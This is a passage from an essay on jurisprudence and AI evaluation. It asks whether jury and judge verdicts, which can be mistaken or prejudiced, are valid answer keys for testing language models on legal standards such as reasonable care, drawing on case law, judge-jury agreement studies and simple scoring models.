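A tester who scored these models against justice would therefore get very different results depending on the prompt, and the prompt that mentioned justice would not always produce the better judge. Someone who accepts Dworkin's ideal would fail the models under both prompts, because Dworkin's right answer must both fit the existing law and justify it. However, Katz and Zamir's findings concern cases where a legal rule conflicts with justice. Under a standard such as reasonable care, a judge cannot follow the law without asking what was reasonable, so the findings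 are only indirectly relevant to the spill. The findings also don't prove that people balance law and justice correctly.

*AI and the Law*, a research summary by one of the pair, reports a related gap between people and GPT-4o in contract disputes. When the other side faced real hardship, people sometimes waived their rights or shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared losses, and it treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally correct. So a model told to be just may apply its own ideal of justice, and few people would choose strict enforcement against a tenant in hospital.

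The three models that Katz and Zamir tested date from 2024 or 2025, and later ones may behave differently. Posner and Saran also found that sympathy did not affect GPT-4o's decisions in a different case, and GPT-5's perfect score on choice of law is consistent with newer models still favoring rules. But GPT-5 was not instructed to do justice in that experiment, so the result can't show whether newer models have learned to balance rules and justice.

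Katz and Zamir also offer a way to evaluate machines when no single answer is demonstrably correct. They change what the decision-maker receives and compare how people and models respond, rather than marking each decision against a key. For example, asking for reasons or supplying precedents affected the humans but had little effect on the models. *AI and the Law* proposes judging such systems on accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness.

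In the spill case, a tester might check accuracy by asking the machine whether the shopper must show that the store had notice of the spill. The tester could check consistency by repeating a question, and bias by changing the shopper's name, to see whether the answer changes. To measure sensitivity, the tester could cut the spill's age from 25 minutes to two and see whether the machine becomes less likely to find the store liable. The tester can do all this without deciding whether hourly inspections were enough. The tester does have to decide which facts should matter, but people are more likely to agree that the spill's age matters and the shopper's name does not than to agree on the verdict.

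Persuasiveness is riskier to reward, because a good lawyer can write a persuasive opinion for either side of the grocery case.

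## Can a verdict that stands be wrong about the standard?

A higher court would uphold a verdict for either side in the grocery case. Defenders of the four tests disagree about whether that makes both verdicts right. If it does, the juries that treated the second shopper more harshly made no mistake, and a machine that copies them makes none either.

On the constitutive view, the standard requires whatever juries find reasonable. The store was careless because the jury found it careless, much as two people are married because a registrar pronounced them married.

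On the evidential view, verdicts are fallible evidence of what the standard requires. They may be the best evidence anyone has, but what the standard requires does not depend on them, just as a patient's temperature does not depend on the thermometer reading. Someone who holds this view need not think that every case has an exact answer.

A proper-conditions view lies between these two. It holds that the standard requires what a jury would find if it were impartial, correctly instructed by the judge and given the relevant evidence. Some philosophers explain colour in a similar way, saying that a wall is yellow if it looks yellow to people with normal eyesight in daylight. Someone who sees a white wall under a yellow lamp can be mistaken about its colour, but there is nothing more to being yellow than looking yellow in the right conditions. Likewise, a jury can get the standard wrong only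 if the proper conditions are not met, for example because it is biased or misinformed.

A defender of the constitutive view still has to decide whether one verdict is enough to settle what the standard requires. If it is, and two juries reach opposite verdicts on the same spill, then the same hourly inspections were careless in one courtroom and careful in the other. The defender can accept this, since a registrar's words also marry only the couple in front of him. But then no verdict would be a reference answer for any other case, and the tester would have nothing to compare a machine's answers with.

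Suppose instead that the general pattern of verdicts settles what the standard requires. The tester now has an answer key, but a jury that departs from the pattern can be wrong even though its verdict stands. So the version of the constitutive view that is most useful for the jury test implies that some standing verdicts are mistaken. A defender could avoid this by saying that the standard is the 70-to-30 spread of verdicts itself, but it is hard to see how a juror could apply a standard like that.

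### Hart's scorer

Much of the constitutive view's appeal is that a verdict ends the dispute. After the last appeal, a law professor's view that the jury got it wrong doesn't change whether the store pays. Hart, who thought that the law leaves some cases open, examined this reasoning in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He used the example of a game to reply to people who say that the law is whatever the courts say it is.

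At first, the players keep score themselves. Each applies the scoring rule as honestly as he can, and they usually agree. Then they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. A player's own count no longer affects the result, so in one sense the score is what the scorer says it is. But the scoring rule hasn't changed, and the scorer's duty is to apply it. He may make an honest mistake, be drunk or cheat, and so record a run when the batsman never moved. The run counts, although the scorer was wrong to record it. The players could allow appeals, but the final appeal would still be decided by a person who can make mistakes.

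Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", whose only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. The scorer cannot be mistaken in that game, because he has no standard to misapply. The players cannot judge the score for themselves and can only predict what he will say.

A store manager planning floor inspections can ask whether hourly checks are careful enough, and a juror who holds out against the other eleven because she thinks an hour is too long is answering the same question. If each verdict settled what reasonable care is, negligence trials would resemble scorer's discretion. The manager could only guess what jurors would say, and the juror would merely have made a bad forecast of the vote, but neither description fits what they are doing.

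The comparison with cricket is weaker in one respect, because reasonable care has no definition as clear as that of a run. Hart himself wrote that courts and other officials have wide discretion in deciding what vague standards require, and that where the meaning of a rule is open, individuals "can only predict how courts will decide". For a 25-minute spill, that sounds rather close to scorer's discretion.

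*Hart on Judicial Discretion* notes that Hart accepted that judges have discretion but denied that this turns their work into the scorer's game, in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is. Shaw's *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* analyses a paper on discretion that Hart wrote at Harvard in 1956. According to Shaw, Hart placed discretion between arbitrary choice and the application of a determinate rule, and thought it had to be reasoned and constrained. On that account, two juries could reach opposite verdicts on the spill without either missing a fact. But a jury that tossed a coin, or held the shopper's name against her, would still have gone wrong, whichever side it favoured.

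The best-known statement about finality comes from Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote in the Supreme Court case *Brown v. Allen* (1953) that he and his fellow justices were "infallible only because we are final". The case concerned federal judges' power to review state criminal trials, which the decision is often credited with broadening, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Brown v. Allen (1953)*. Taken alone, Jackson's remark seems to make Hart's point, since it mocks the idea that having the last word makes anyone right.

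The sentences before it are harder to reconcile with the evidential view. Jackson observed that whenever one court reviews another, it reverses some of the decisions, because their judges have different outlooks. He thought that a court above the Supreme Court would reverse many of the Supreme Court's own reversals. A higher court's disagreement is therefore poor evidence that the lower court was wrong. But Jackson concluded that reversal does not prove that justice is "thereby better done", which assumes that a court can do justice better or worse. He doubted that higher courts are better at finding the right answer, without denying that there is one.

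### How courts treat jury error

The way courts deal with jury error is better evidence than a game. A trial judge instructs the jurors on the law, and an appellate court can order a new trial if a faulty instruction may have affected the verdict. If the evidence allows only one reasonable verdict, the judge can direct it, taking the decision away from the jury.

An American trial judge can also order a new trial because the verdict goes against the clear weight of the evidence. In most federal courts she may do so even when a reasonable jury could have reached that verdict. She can therefore treat a permissible verdict as a probable mistake, which is difficult to explain if a verdict is correct simply because the jury reached it.

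The remedy gives the defender of juries some support, however, because the judge has another jury hear the case instead of replacing the verdict with her own opinion of the store's inspections. A legal system that responds to a doubtful verdict with a second jury still trusts juries more than judges on reasonable care. This practice fits the proper-conditions view well, and also the version of the constitutive view on which the pattern of verdicts counts.

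Courts leave many other errors alone, which a defender can cite as evidence that courts do not really regard them as errors. In 1785 the English judge Lord Mansfield refused to hear jurors' evidence that their jury had decided a case by a game of chance. American courts adopted versions of his rule, which lawyers call the no-impeachment rule, and Congress put one into the Federal Rules of Evidence in 1975 as Rule 606(b). Under that rule, jurors may not attack a verdict by testifying about what happened in their deliberations or what influenced their votes. They may testify that somebody brought in outside information (such as a newspaper article), that an outsider put pressure on a juror, or that the jury filled in the verdict form wrongly.

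*Tanner v. United States* (1987) shows how much the rule can protect. A federal jury convicted two men of fraud over contracts for a road at a Florida power plant. A juror later told investigators that the jury had been "on one big party". He said that seven jurors drank alcohol during lunch breaks, that he and three others regularly smoked marijuana, that two jurors used cocaine, and that some fell asleep during the trial. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge had been right to refuse a hearing at which jurors would testify. The majority reasoned that a juror's drinking was no more an outside influence than a virus or a lack of sleep.

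The Court did not say that a jury in that state gets the right answer. It thought Hardy's evidence of incapacity was weak, because he had denied that he and his drinking companions were drunk. But it conceded that inquiries after the verdict would expose some verdicts that juries had reached "after irresponsible or improper juror behavior". It refused the hearing because losing parties would harass jurors, jurors would stop speaking frankly, verdicts would never be final and the public would lose trust in the system. It also doubted that the jury system "could survive such efforts to perfect it". The Court would not have needed these reasons for not looking for errors if there were no errors to find.

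The rule's details support the same reading. Tanner's lawyers could still attack the verdict with evidence from anyone except the jurors, and the trial judge invited them to. One of the lawyers testified that he had seen a juror in "a sort of giggly mood", but that was not enough. If the jury's verdict could not be mistaken, there would be no reason to let a court officer or a waiter testify about whether the jurors were drunk. The rule restricts the kinds of evidence a court will hear but does not change the jurors' duties.

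A shopper who misses the deadline for suing similarly loses her case, but nobody concludes from this that the store took reasonable care. On MacMahon's account, the duty of good faith in contracts is another standard that requires more than courts enforce.

Critics of *Tanner*, like its defenders, are arguing about how much error is tolerable. Grant (2022) objects that the decision rests on fear that the jury system might not survive an inquiry and neglects whether the system is adequate. *Becoming Penelopes*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, describes the federal approach as a judgment that finality outweighs the risk of juror misconduct.

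### The exception for racial animus

Thirty years later, in *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017), the Supreme Court made an exception to the no-impeachment rule. A Colorado jury had convicted Miguel Angel Peña-Rodriguez of harassment and unlawful sexual contact after two teenage sisters identified him as the man who had assaulted them. Two jurors then told his lawyer that a third juror, a former law-enforcement officer, had said during deliberations that he believed the defendant was guilty "because he's Mexican". That juror had also dismissed an alibi witness as an illegal immigrant, although the witness had testified that he was a legal resident.

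The trial judge accepted that the juror seemed biased but refused a new trial because of Colorado's version of the rule, and the state's supreme court agreed by four votes to three. The US Supreme Court reversed. It held that if a juror clearly states that he relied on racial stereotypes or animus to convict a criminal defendant, the trial court must be able to consider the evidence. The statement has to suggest that racial animus was a significant motive for the juror's vote, so a passing offensive remark is not enough.

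The decision changed which evidence a court may hear, but not what jurors may consider, since the former officer's reasoning was already improper. For 30 years some courts had excluded such statements while others admitted them, and at least 16 jurisdictions already recognized an exception for racial bias. The more natural description is that jurors everywhere were forbidden to consider ethnicity, but Colorado's courts would not hear proof that a juror had done so. It would be strange to say that ethnicity had been part of the standard of proof in Colorado but not in those jurisdictions.

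The Court also called the juror misconduct in its earlier cases "troubling and unacceptable", even though it had let those verdicts stand. Besides the drinking in *Tanner*, one jury had allegedly set damages by averaging its members' figures, and the forewoman in a civil case, *Warger v. Shauers*, had allegedly hidden her bias during jury selection. The Court said it was treating race differently because racial bias was a recurring problem that threatened the whole system, while the other misconduct came from single juries or jurors who had gone astray. According to *No-Impeachment Rule*, commentators have questioned whether the exception should stop at race. The Court did not defend that limit by saying that other biases are acceptable grounds for a verdict.

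The history in the opinion creates a bigger problem for the version of the constitutive view that relies on a pattern of verdicts. In 1865 and 1866, all-white juries in Texas decided 500 prosecutions of white defendants charged with killing Black people, and they acquitted every defendant. If the pattern makes the law, killing a Black person was not a crime in Texas when the killer was white. It isn't plausible that all 500 defendants were innocent. A defender could reply, correctly, that the pattern describes how little protection Black Texans could expect, which is what Holmes's client would want to know. But people condemned the acquittals because the law against killing did cover the victims and the juries had refused to apply it.

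### Juries that refuse to apply the law

Jury nullification raises the same issue in criminal cases. An acquittal is even more final than a negligence verdict, because the Constitution forbids a second trial for the same offence and the prosecution cannot appeal. But a jury that nullifies does not change what the law required of the defendant, so its verdict can be final without being correct.

The leading American decision arose from the disappearance of Maurice Fitzgerald, second mate of the ship *Hesper*, in January 1893. Prosecutors charged three of the crew with murdering him and throwing his body overboard. At the trial of two of them, Herman Sparf and Hans Hansen, the judge told the jurors that they might have the power to convict the men of a lesser crime such as manslaughter, but that nothing in the evidence would justify it. The jury came back for further instructions and then found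 both men guilty of murder.

Justice John Marshall Harlan, in *Sparf v. United States* (1895), wrote for the majority that the judge had stated the law correctly. A manslaughter verdict would have broken the jurors' "obligation to render a true verdict", and they would have been changing the punishment for "an offense actually committed". Both phrases assume that the killing was murder or not, whatever the jury called it. The Supreme Court held that federal juries in criminal cases have a duty to take the law from the court and apply it, although a general verdict of "guilty" or "not guilty" necessarily combines law and fact. So the jury has a power that it has no right to use. (Hansen's conviction stood. Sparf got a new trial because the judge had let the jury use one of Hansen's confessions against him.)

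An older view gave juries more power. Harlan discusses the report of an early case, *Brailsford*, in which Chief Justice John Jay apparently told jurors that they had a right to determine the law as well as the facts. Harlan repeats a later judge's doubts about the report's accuracy. Justice Horace Gray, joined by one colleague, dissented because he thought the case had not gone to the jury as the Constitution requires.

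But even Jay's reported instruction does not support the constitutive view. He asked the jurors to respect the judges' opinion on the law because judges are presumably "the best judges" of it. Nobody can be a better or worse judge of something that his own decision creates, so by Jay's reasoning the jurors' right to decide the law would not make their answer correct.

People who admire nullification also distinguish between the law and the verdict. They praise northern jurors for defying a wicked statute by refusing to convict people who had helped fugitive slaves. Those acquittals would not have been defiance if an acquittal meant that the statute did not cover the defendant's conduct.

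*Sparf* is only partly relevant to the grocery spill. A juror can depart from a judge's definition of murder or manslaughter. But a judge who instructs on reasonable care leaves most of the evaluation to the jurors, so a juror who thinks hourly checks are adequate is hardly defying her. The case shows that a standing verdict can be wrong about the law the judge gave, but not that a jury following its instructions could be wrong about whether the store's inspections were adequate.

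### What jurors ask themselves

The four-step argument doesn't show that jurors' prejudice is part of the standard. It relies on the facts that juries usually have the last word and that courts have kept them despite their prejudice. But Hart's scorer also has the last word and can still be wrong, and the reasoning in *Tanner* and *Peña-Rodriguez* suggests that courts let some prejudiced verdicts stand because the remedy would do more harm.

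The conclusion also misdescribes the question jurors answer. The judge asks them whether the store took reasonable care, not what juries usually say about stores. One juror might argue that an hour is too long in an aisle full of glass bottles, and another might be persuaded and admit that she had been wrong. If they were trying to match other juries, the bottles would matter only as a clue to what those juries would say.

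The comparison with English grammar fails here. A child who wonders whether to say "goed" has nothing to find out except how English speakers talk, but a juror can know exactly what most people think about hourly inspections and still believe they are too lax. Judge Hand reasoned that way about the tugs without radios, and nobody accuses him of misunderstanding the word "reasonable".

A determined defender can answer that jurors may be mistaken about what they are doing. People once argued sincerely over which planet governed a person's temperament, though there was no fact to discover. The juror's question is good evidence of how jurors understand their job, but it doesn't prove that every answer they give is true or false.

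### The defender's best reply

A defender of the jury test makes the strongest case by conceding that some verdicts that stand are mistakes. Judges tell jurors to ignore a party's race, not to decide by chance and to follow the instructions, so a verdict that breaks these rules is wrong. Even with those verdicts set aside, honest, sober and impartial juries disagree about the spill, and nothing in the statutes or precedents shows that one group is wrong. Hart himself says that officials make vague standards determinate, and Jackson would attribute a higher court's contrary opinion to a different outlook. The defender can therefore argue that, outside the prejudice and misconduct the law condemns, there is no independent fact for juries to get wrong, and a machine should match their verdicts.

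This is the proper-conditions view rather than the constitutive view of the four-step argument, because it drops the words "prejudice included". It fits most of the practices above. It explains why judges give instructions, why a doubtful verdict leads to another jury, and why the Court could call misconduct unacceptable while refusing to look for it.

Its main difficulty is saying what "impartial" means. Suppose an impartial juror has none of the prejudices that the law currently condemns. Then the standard changes whenever the law condemns different prejudices, and a jury that shared a prejudice nobody had yet condemned made no mistake. One example may be the belief that people who shop with small children have only themselves to blame if they fall. Suppose instead that an impartial juror ignores everything irrelevant to reasonable care. This definition covers prejudices that nobody has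 noticed yet, but it depends on an idea of relevance that does not come from juries, so the defender has in effect borrowed part of the evidential view.

Lax standards raise a similar problem. A whole community may underestimate a danger, as tug owners did with storms, without breaking any instruction. If information is one of the proper conditions, a defender of the other view can say the jurors needed better evidence about the danger. But if the jurors knew the danger and didn't care enough about it, only the evidential view allows anyone to say they were wrong.

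### From 70 to 55

If each verdict settles its own case, none of the 200 juries in the spill example erred, and the fall from 70 findings of negligence to 55 is not an error. If the pattern of verdicts settles what the standard requires, the second shopper was entitled to less than the first, and a machine that gave her 70 would be too generous.

On the evidential view, these numbers alone don't show that the second shopper received more wrong verdicts. If hourly inspections were careless, 30 juries were wrong about the first shopper and 45 about the second. But if the inspections were adequate, 70 were wrong about the first and only 55 about the second, and prejudice would have made the verdicts more accurate by accident. Someone who holds this view can still say that the standard required the same of the store in both cases, so the name should have made no difference, and that some juries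 decided for a reason that had nothing to do with the floor.

On the proper-conditions view, the 55 gives a tester little evidence about reasonable care, because some of those juries were not impartial. The 70 may be too high, because a familiar name may have won the first shopper some sympathy. Without juries that heard the case under several names, or with no name at all, neither figure is clearly the unprejudiced one.

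A court could not correct the drop in verdicts for the shopper by reviewing verdicts one at a time. If the name never helped the shopper, about 15 of the 45 verdicts for the store in the second group were due to the name, but the verdict forms would not show which ones. The exception in *Peña-Rodriguez* would not apply unless a juror had openly expressed bias, and the Court framed it for criminal convictions. In *Warger*, the civil case about the forewoman, the Supreme Court applied the no-impeachment rule even to a claim that a juror had lied during jury selection. These verdicts would stand for lack of proof, which is a poor reason to include them in an answer key.

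An experiment could challenge the view that the prejudice is part of the standard. A researcher could tell mock jurors who ruled against the second shopper that juries had treated an identical claim under a familiar name more favourably, and ask whether they stood by their verdicts. If most withdrew them, they had been trying to judge the inspections, and by their own account the name had misled them. If most said that a foreigner deserves less care, the constitutive view would describe that community accurately, though a critic would call the community wrong. Jurors may hide a prejudice once somebody points it out, so withdrawals would be weaker evidence than they seem.

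Better-informed juries would test the evidential view. A researcher could tell them how often customers fall, how badly they are hurt and what extra inspections cost, and give them more time to deliberate. If the 70–30 split shifted towards one verdict, some of the original juries had probably missed something. If it stayed the same, and neither side could find a mistake in the other's reasoning, a believer in the evidential view would have to explain what fact the losing side was missing. Efficient precaution and equal respect are both attempts to say what that fact is, and they led to opposite verdicts on the invented figures for the spill. A good argument for choosing between them would support the evidential view more than further jury trials would.

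## How much disagreement among human decision-makers is error?

Anyone who thinks verdicts can be wrong needs to know how often they are before using them as reference answers. Nobody has a list of correct verdicts to check them against, so researchers have sought a second opinion on the same cases, from a judge who sat through the trial or a doctor who read the file, and counted how often it matched the outcome.

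### Judges who watched the same trial

In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided the cases juries heard in their courtrooms. Their book *The American Jury* (1966) covers 3,576 criminal trials before 555 judges. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues repeated part of the study in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2005), using 318 trials held in 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, Washington and the Bronx. They asked judges to write down their own verdicts before the jury announced its verdict. In the table, each hung jury (one that could not reach a verdict) counts as half a conviction and half an acquittal.

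| Outcome | 1950s trials | 2000–01 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and jury both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Judge and jury both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| Total agreement | 78% | 75% |

The two studies had similar results even though the trials were held almost 50 years apart, and in both the judges were harsher than the juries. Kalven and Zeisel also studied civil cases, which are closer to the grocery spill. According to *Decisionmaking About General Damages*, judges and juries agreed in 79 per cent of their personal injury cases, and the juries were no more likely than the judges to favour the injured person.

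Judges and juries both convict most defendants, so much of their nearly 80 per cent agreement could arise by chance. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, calculates that a judge and a jury who convicted at these rates independently would still agree 62 per cent of the time. The judges' verdicts were also hypothetical, and a judge might have decided differently if the verdict could have sent someone to prison.

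### From agreement to accuracy

Under some strong assumptions, a tester can turn an agreement rate into an estimate of how often verdicts are right. Suppose that every case has one correct verdict, that the judge and the jury each reach it with probability *q*, and that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. They agree if both are right, which has probability *q*², or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *q*)². Two wrong verdicts always match, because a criminal verdict can only be "guilty" or "not guilty". So:

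agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

For Kalven and Zeisel's 78 per cent, this gives a *q* of about 0.87, or roughly one wrong verdict in eight. The equation has a second solution, about 0.13, because a judge and jury who were each wrong about seven times in eight would agree just as often. Choosing 0.87 means assuming that verdicts are usually right.

Spencer uses a more general version of this formula and leaves out hung juries, which raises the agreement rate to 80 per cent for the 1950s trials and 77 per cent for the later ones. He estimates that juries were right in at most 89 per cent of the older trials and 87 per cent of the newer ones. He says "at most" because he thinks judges are probably at least as accurate as juries and the two probably tend to make the same mistakes. If judges were right ten percentage points more often than juries, for example, his estimate for juries in the newer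 trials would fall to 82 per cent.

A verdict can be correct under the rules of proof or correct about what happened. If the defendant stole the car but the prosecution's evidence was weak, an acquittal is correct only in the first sense. Spencer argues that his ceiling holds in either sense, but a tester still has to choose one, because the choice determines whether a benchmark counts that acquittal as right or wrong.

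The estimates also depend on which cases reach trial. Judge and jury agreed in 89 per cent of the Phoenix trials but 64 per cent of those in Washington. From these rates, the formula estimates that Phoenix verdicts were right 94 per cent of the time and Washington verdicts 76 per cent. But Eisenberg and colleagues warn that the courts may have been trying different mixes of cases. If prosecutors in one city settle the clear cases by plea bargain, the remaining trials will be harder, and judges and juries there will disagree more even if they are just as good as those elsewhere.

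### Mistakes that judge and jury share

The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that the judge and the jury err independently. They hear the same witnesses, so a convincing liar can lead both to the same wrong verdict. They may also both be wrong because they share the prejudices of their town.

If judge and jury agree in 78 of 100 trials, they disagree in 22. If each case has one correct verdict, exactly one of them is wrong in each of those 22, which makes an average of 11 errors each. The formula adds between one and two trials in which both are wrong by coincidence, which gives an accuracy of about 87 per cent. If instead lying witnesses or a shared prejudice led both to the wrong verdict in ten trials, each would be wrong in about 21 trials and right in only 79, but they would still agree in 78.

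The agreement rate does not show how many of the agreed verdicts are wrong. If judge and jury were wrong in all 78 trials on which they agreed, each would be right about 11 per cent of the time. That would be absurd for real courts, but we can say so only because we have other reasons to trust trials. In the grocery example, if judges disliked the second shopper's foreign name as much as juries did, they would agree more often about her case, and the formula would produce a higher accuracy estimate for both.

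Spencer also built a more elaborate model, which treats the correct verdict as an unknown and uses judges' and jurors' ratings of the strength of the evidence in the newer trials. With it, he estimated that juries were accurate in 83 to 85 per cent of cases and judges in 87 or 88 per cent. In his preferred version, juries convicted about 25 per cent of the defendants they should have acquitted and acquitted 14 per cent of those they should have convicted. Judges would have wrongly convicted 37 per cent and wrongly acquitted 2 per cent of the same groups. By these estimates, judges were slightly more accurate overall but more often wrong about defendants who should have been acquitted.

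These figures are uncertain because the sample was small and the model assumes that judge and jury err independently, given the correct verdict and how strong each thought the evidence was. Spencer concedes that false evidence could mislead both, and writes that his estimates are no basis for action except further studies.

### Close cases and open ones

Judges and juries disagreed much more often when the evidence was close. Spencer reports Joseph Gastwirth and Michael Sinclair's reanalysis of some of Kalven and Zeisel's cases, in which judge and jury agreed in 614 of the 675 cases that the judge called clear (91 per cent), but in only 307 of the 516 that the judge called close (59 per cent). About three-quarters of the disagreements came from close cases.

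A close case can still have a right answer. If a judge and jury disagree about whether the defendant was the man at the window, one of them is wrong. The grocery spill is different because nobody disputes the facts, yet juries still split 70 to 30 over whether an hourly check was careful enough.

According to the encyclopedia article *Jury*, 34 per cent of the disagreements in Kalven and Zeisel's criminal trials came from differences over the facts alone, 21 per cent from differences over values alone, and 45 per cent from both. A jury's values might lead it, for instance, to take a broader view of self-defence than the law does. Kalven and Zeisel suggested that close evidence "liberated" jurors from the law and let them act on their own values (Farrell and Givelber 2010, *Liberation Reconsidered*). As critics of their book have pointed out, these explanations rest largely on what judges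 thought had influenced the jurors.

Some disagreements between judges and juries were about how much proof is enough. Eisenberg and colleagues had judges rate the evidence from 1, strongly for the defence, to 7, strongly for the prosecution. In cases rated 4, judges would have convicted about 65 per cent of defendants, while juries convicted about half. Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that juries demand stronger evidence before they convict. The law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt but does not express it as a probability. A judge and a jury could therefore agree exactly on how likely the defendant was to be guilty and still reach different verdicts, without either clearly being mistaken.

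The accuracy formula assumes that one verdict is correct, so it cannot represent a case in which the law permits either. Two juries picked at random from the 100 in the grocery case will agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 per cent. Putting 0.58 into the formula gives a *q* of exactly 0.7, which is just the majority's share, because the higher solution treats the more popular verdict as the correct one. If the law permits either verdict in this case, all 100 juries decided lawfully and the estimate of 70 per cent accuracy is meaningless.

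*Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (Fischman 2014) distinguishes three things that an agreement rate combines. Inconsistency is the chance that two judges would decide the same case differently. Indeterminacy is the share of cases in which the law does not require a unique result. Error is the share of cases in which the judge's decision conflicts with the result the law requires. Researchers can estimate bounds on inconsistency by comparing decisions, but they cannot measure indeterminacy or error separately. Fischman shows that they can still calculate the minimum error for any given amount of indeterminacy.

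By his reasoning, if the law required a single verdict in each of the 100 trials, the 22 disagreements would mean an average error rate of at least 11 per cent. If the law left ten of the disputed cases open, only 12 would have to involve an error, and the minimum would fall to 6 per cent. If it left all 22 open, the minimum would be zero. Dworkin thought that nearly every case has a right answer, so a follower of his has to conclude that there was substantial error in these trials, while someone who thinks the law often leaves cases open need not conclude that there was any.

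Agreement can fall as decisions improve. Fischman imagines a court with two judges who always agree and are always wrong. A third judge joins them and decides every case correctly. The court now makes fewer errors, but its judges disagree far more often.

### Doctors' second opinions

Asking people outside the courtroom is one way to catch errors that judges and juries share. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) had doctors review 1,452 closed malpractice claims from five American insurers. The doctors read the insurer's file and the medical records, spent an average of 1.6 hours on each claim, and judged on a six-point scale whether a medical error had injured the patient.

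The outcome matched the doctors' view in 73 per cent of claims, with patients receiving money where the doctors found an error and nothing where they found none. Payment also became steadily more likely as the doctors grew more confident that there had been an error, rising from 19 per cent of claims with little or no evidence of one to 84 per cent of those where they were virtually certain. This gives some support to the evidential view of verdicts, since the outcomes appear to follow something the legal process did not create.

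However, insurers settled or closed most of these claims out of court, and only 15 per cent ended in a verdict. The doctors gave an opinion on 208 of the trials. Patients won 39 of the 91 in which the doctors found an error and 11 of the 117 in which they didn't. The verdicts therefore matched the doctors' view in 145 trials, or 70 per cent. In most of the others, the patient lost although the doctors had found an error.

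These losses could have causes other than bad verdicts. A patient has to prove her case, so a jury that finds the evidence evenly balanced should rule for the doctor. The reviewers also looked for error, which they defined as a plan that failed or was the wrong plan, and a doctor can make an error without being negligent. Studdert and colleagues add that error and negligence are so close that experts struggle to explain the difference.

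The reviewers could also be wrong. When a second doctor reviewed some of the same files, the two reviewers agreed moderately well, with a kappa of 0.63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For missed or delayed diagnoses, kappa was only 0.42, compared with 0.47 for judges and juries in the 1950s trials. The reviewers also knew how each claim had ended, although Studdert and colleagues told them to ignore it. A doctor who knows that the insurer paid may look harder for a mistake, so the 73 per cent may be too high.

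### Variation among judges

Judges disagree with one another as well as with juries. In a review of research on software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026, *Man and Machine*) also discuss studies that found extreme differences between judges who were randomly assigned asylum and immigration cases. With enough cases, random assignment should have given the judges similar mixes of applicants, so the differences probably came from the judges.

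Rates like these give only a rough idea of how often judges would disagree about the same case. Fischman illustrates the problem with two Supreme Court justices. From 2000 to 2009, Clarence Thomas voted for the liberal side 29 per cent of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62 per cent. These rates are consistent with the two disagreeing in anywhere from 33 to 91 per cent of cases.

Variation between decision-makers on the same case, or within one decision-maker from day to day, is often called noise. Some of it is plainly error. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence that judges are sometimes less likely to rule one way just after they have ruled that way, as if a run of similar rulings had to end. They also list biases that push many judges in the same direction, such as harsher treatment of people from other ethnic groups, and hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as foreseeable once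 it has happened. Hindsight bias could matter a great deal in negligence cases, because everyone in the courtroom already knows that the harm occurred.

Other variation reflects a choice between two kinds of mistake. A judge deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial can release someone who will commit a crime or jail someone who won't. Stricter judges make fewer of the first mistake and more of the second. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue that such differences are not necessarily irrational, since judges may disagree about which mistake is worse. They add that political views can distort how judges read evidence and precedents.

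Bail is unusual because later events show whether some decisions were mistaken. In a 2018 study that the review describes, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's predictions of whether defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48 per cent, which is hard to defend as a preference for strictness or leniency. A second program, trained only to predict the judges' decisions, did better at reducing crime than the judges, perhaps because it applied their usual habits without their lapses.

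### What a better machine would score

A tester who used those judges' decisions as reference answers would have marked the program wrong each time it avoided one of their lapses. Any agreement score based on verdicts that contain errors has the same problem. The table assumes that every case has one correct verdict and that the reference verdicts are right 87 per cent of the time, about what the simple formula gives.

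| Machine | Correct answers | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 87% |
| Right except where it copies half of the verdicts' errors | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| As accurate as the verdicts, with independent errors | 87% | 77% |
| Copies every verdict, errors included | 87% | 100% |

Only 87 in every 100 of the human verdicts are correct, so a machine that never makes a mistake scores 87 per cent, 13 points below one that copies every verdict. A machine that scores above 87 per cent must be repeating some of the humans' mistakes. Training a machine to score higher than that would mean training it to make mistakes.

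The loss can be much larger in a difficult area of law. If the choice-of-law experiment had used the judges' rulings as the answer key, GPT-5's perfect score would have fallen to about 52 per cent, the rate at which the judges chose the correct law.

A tester can reduce this problem by collecting several verdicts on each case and using the majority. If juries are right 87 per cent of the time and err independently, the majority of three juries is right about 95 per cent of the time and the majority of five about 98 per cent. But a majority, like an average of judges' sentences, keeps any error that most of its members share. If the law permits either verdict, neither is an error, and taking the majority just hides the minority's view.

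### Scoring the spread of verdicts

The grocery case shows what a tester loses by scoring single verdicts when juries reasonably disagree. Suppose the tester compares each of the machine's answers with the verdict of one jury picked at random from the 100, of which 70 found the store negligent. A machine that answers "negligent" with probability *x* matches the jury with this probability:

0.7*x* + 0.3(1 − *x*) = 0.3 + 0.4*x*

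The score rises with *x*, so the best strategy is to answer "negligent" every time. A machine that reproduces the juries' split scores considerably lower.

| How the machine answers | Agreement with a random jury | Agreement with the majority | Distance from the juries' split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "negligent" | 70% | 100% | 30 points |
| "Negligent" 70 times in 100 | 58% | 70% | 0 points |
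| "Negligent" 50 times in 100 | 50% | 50% | 20 points |

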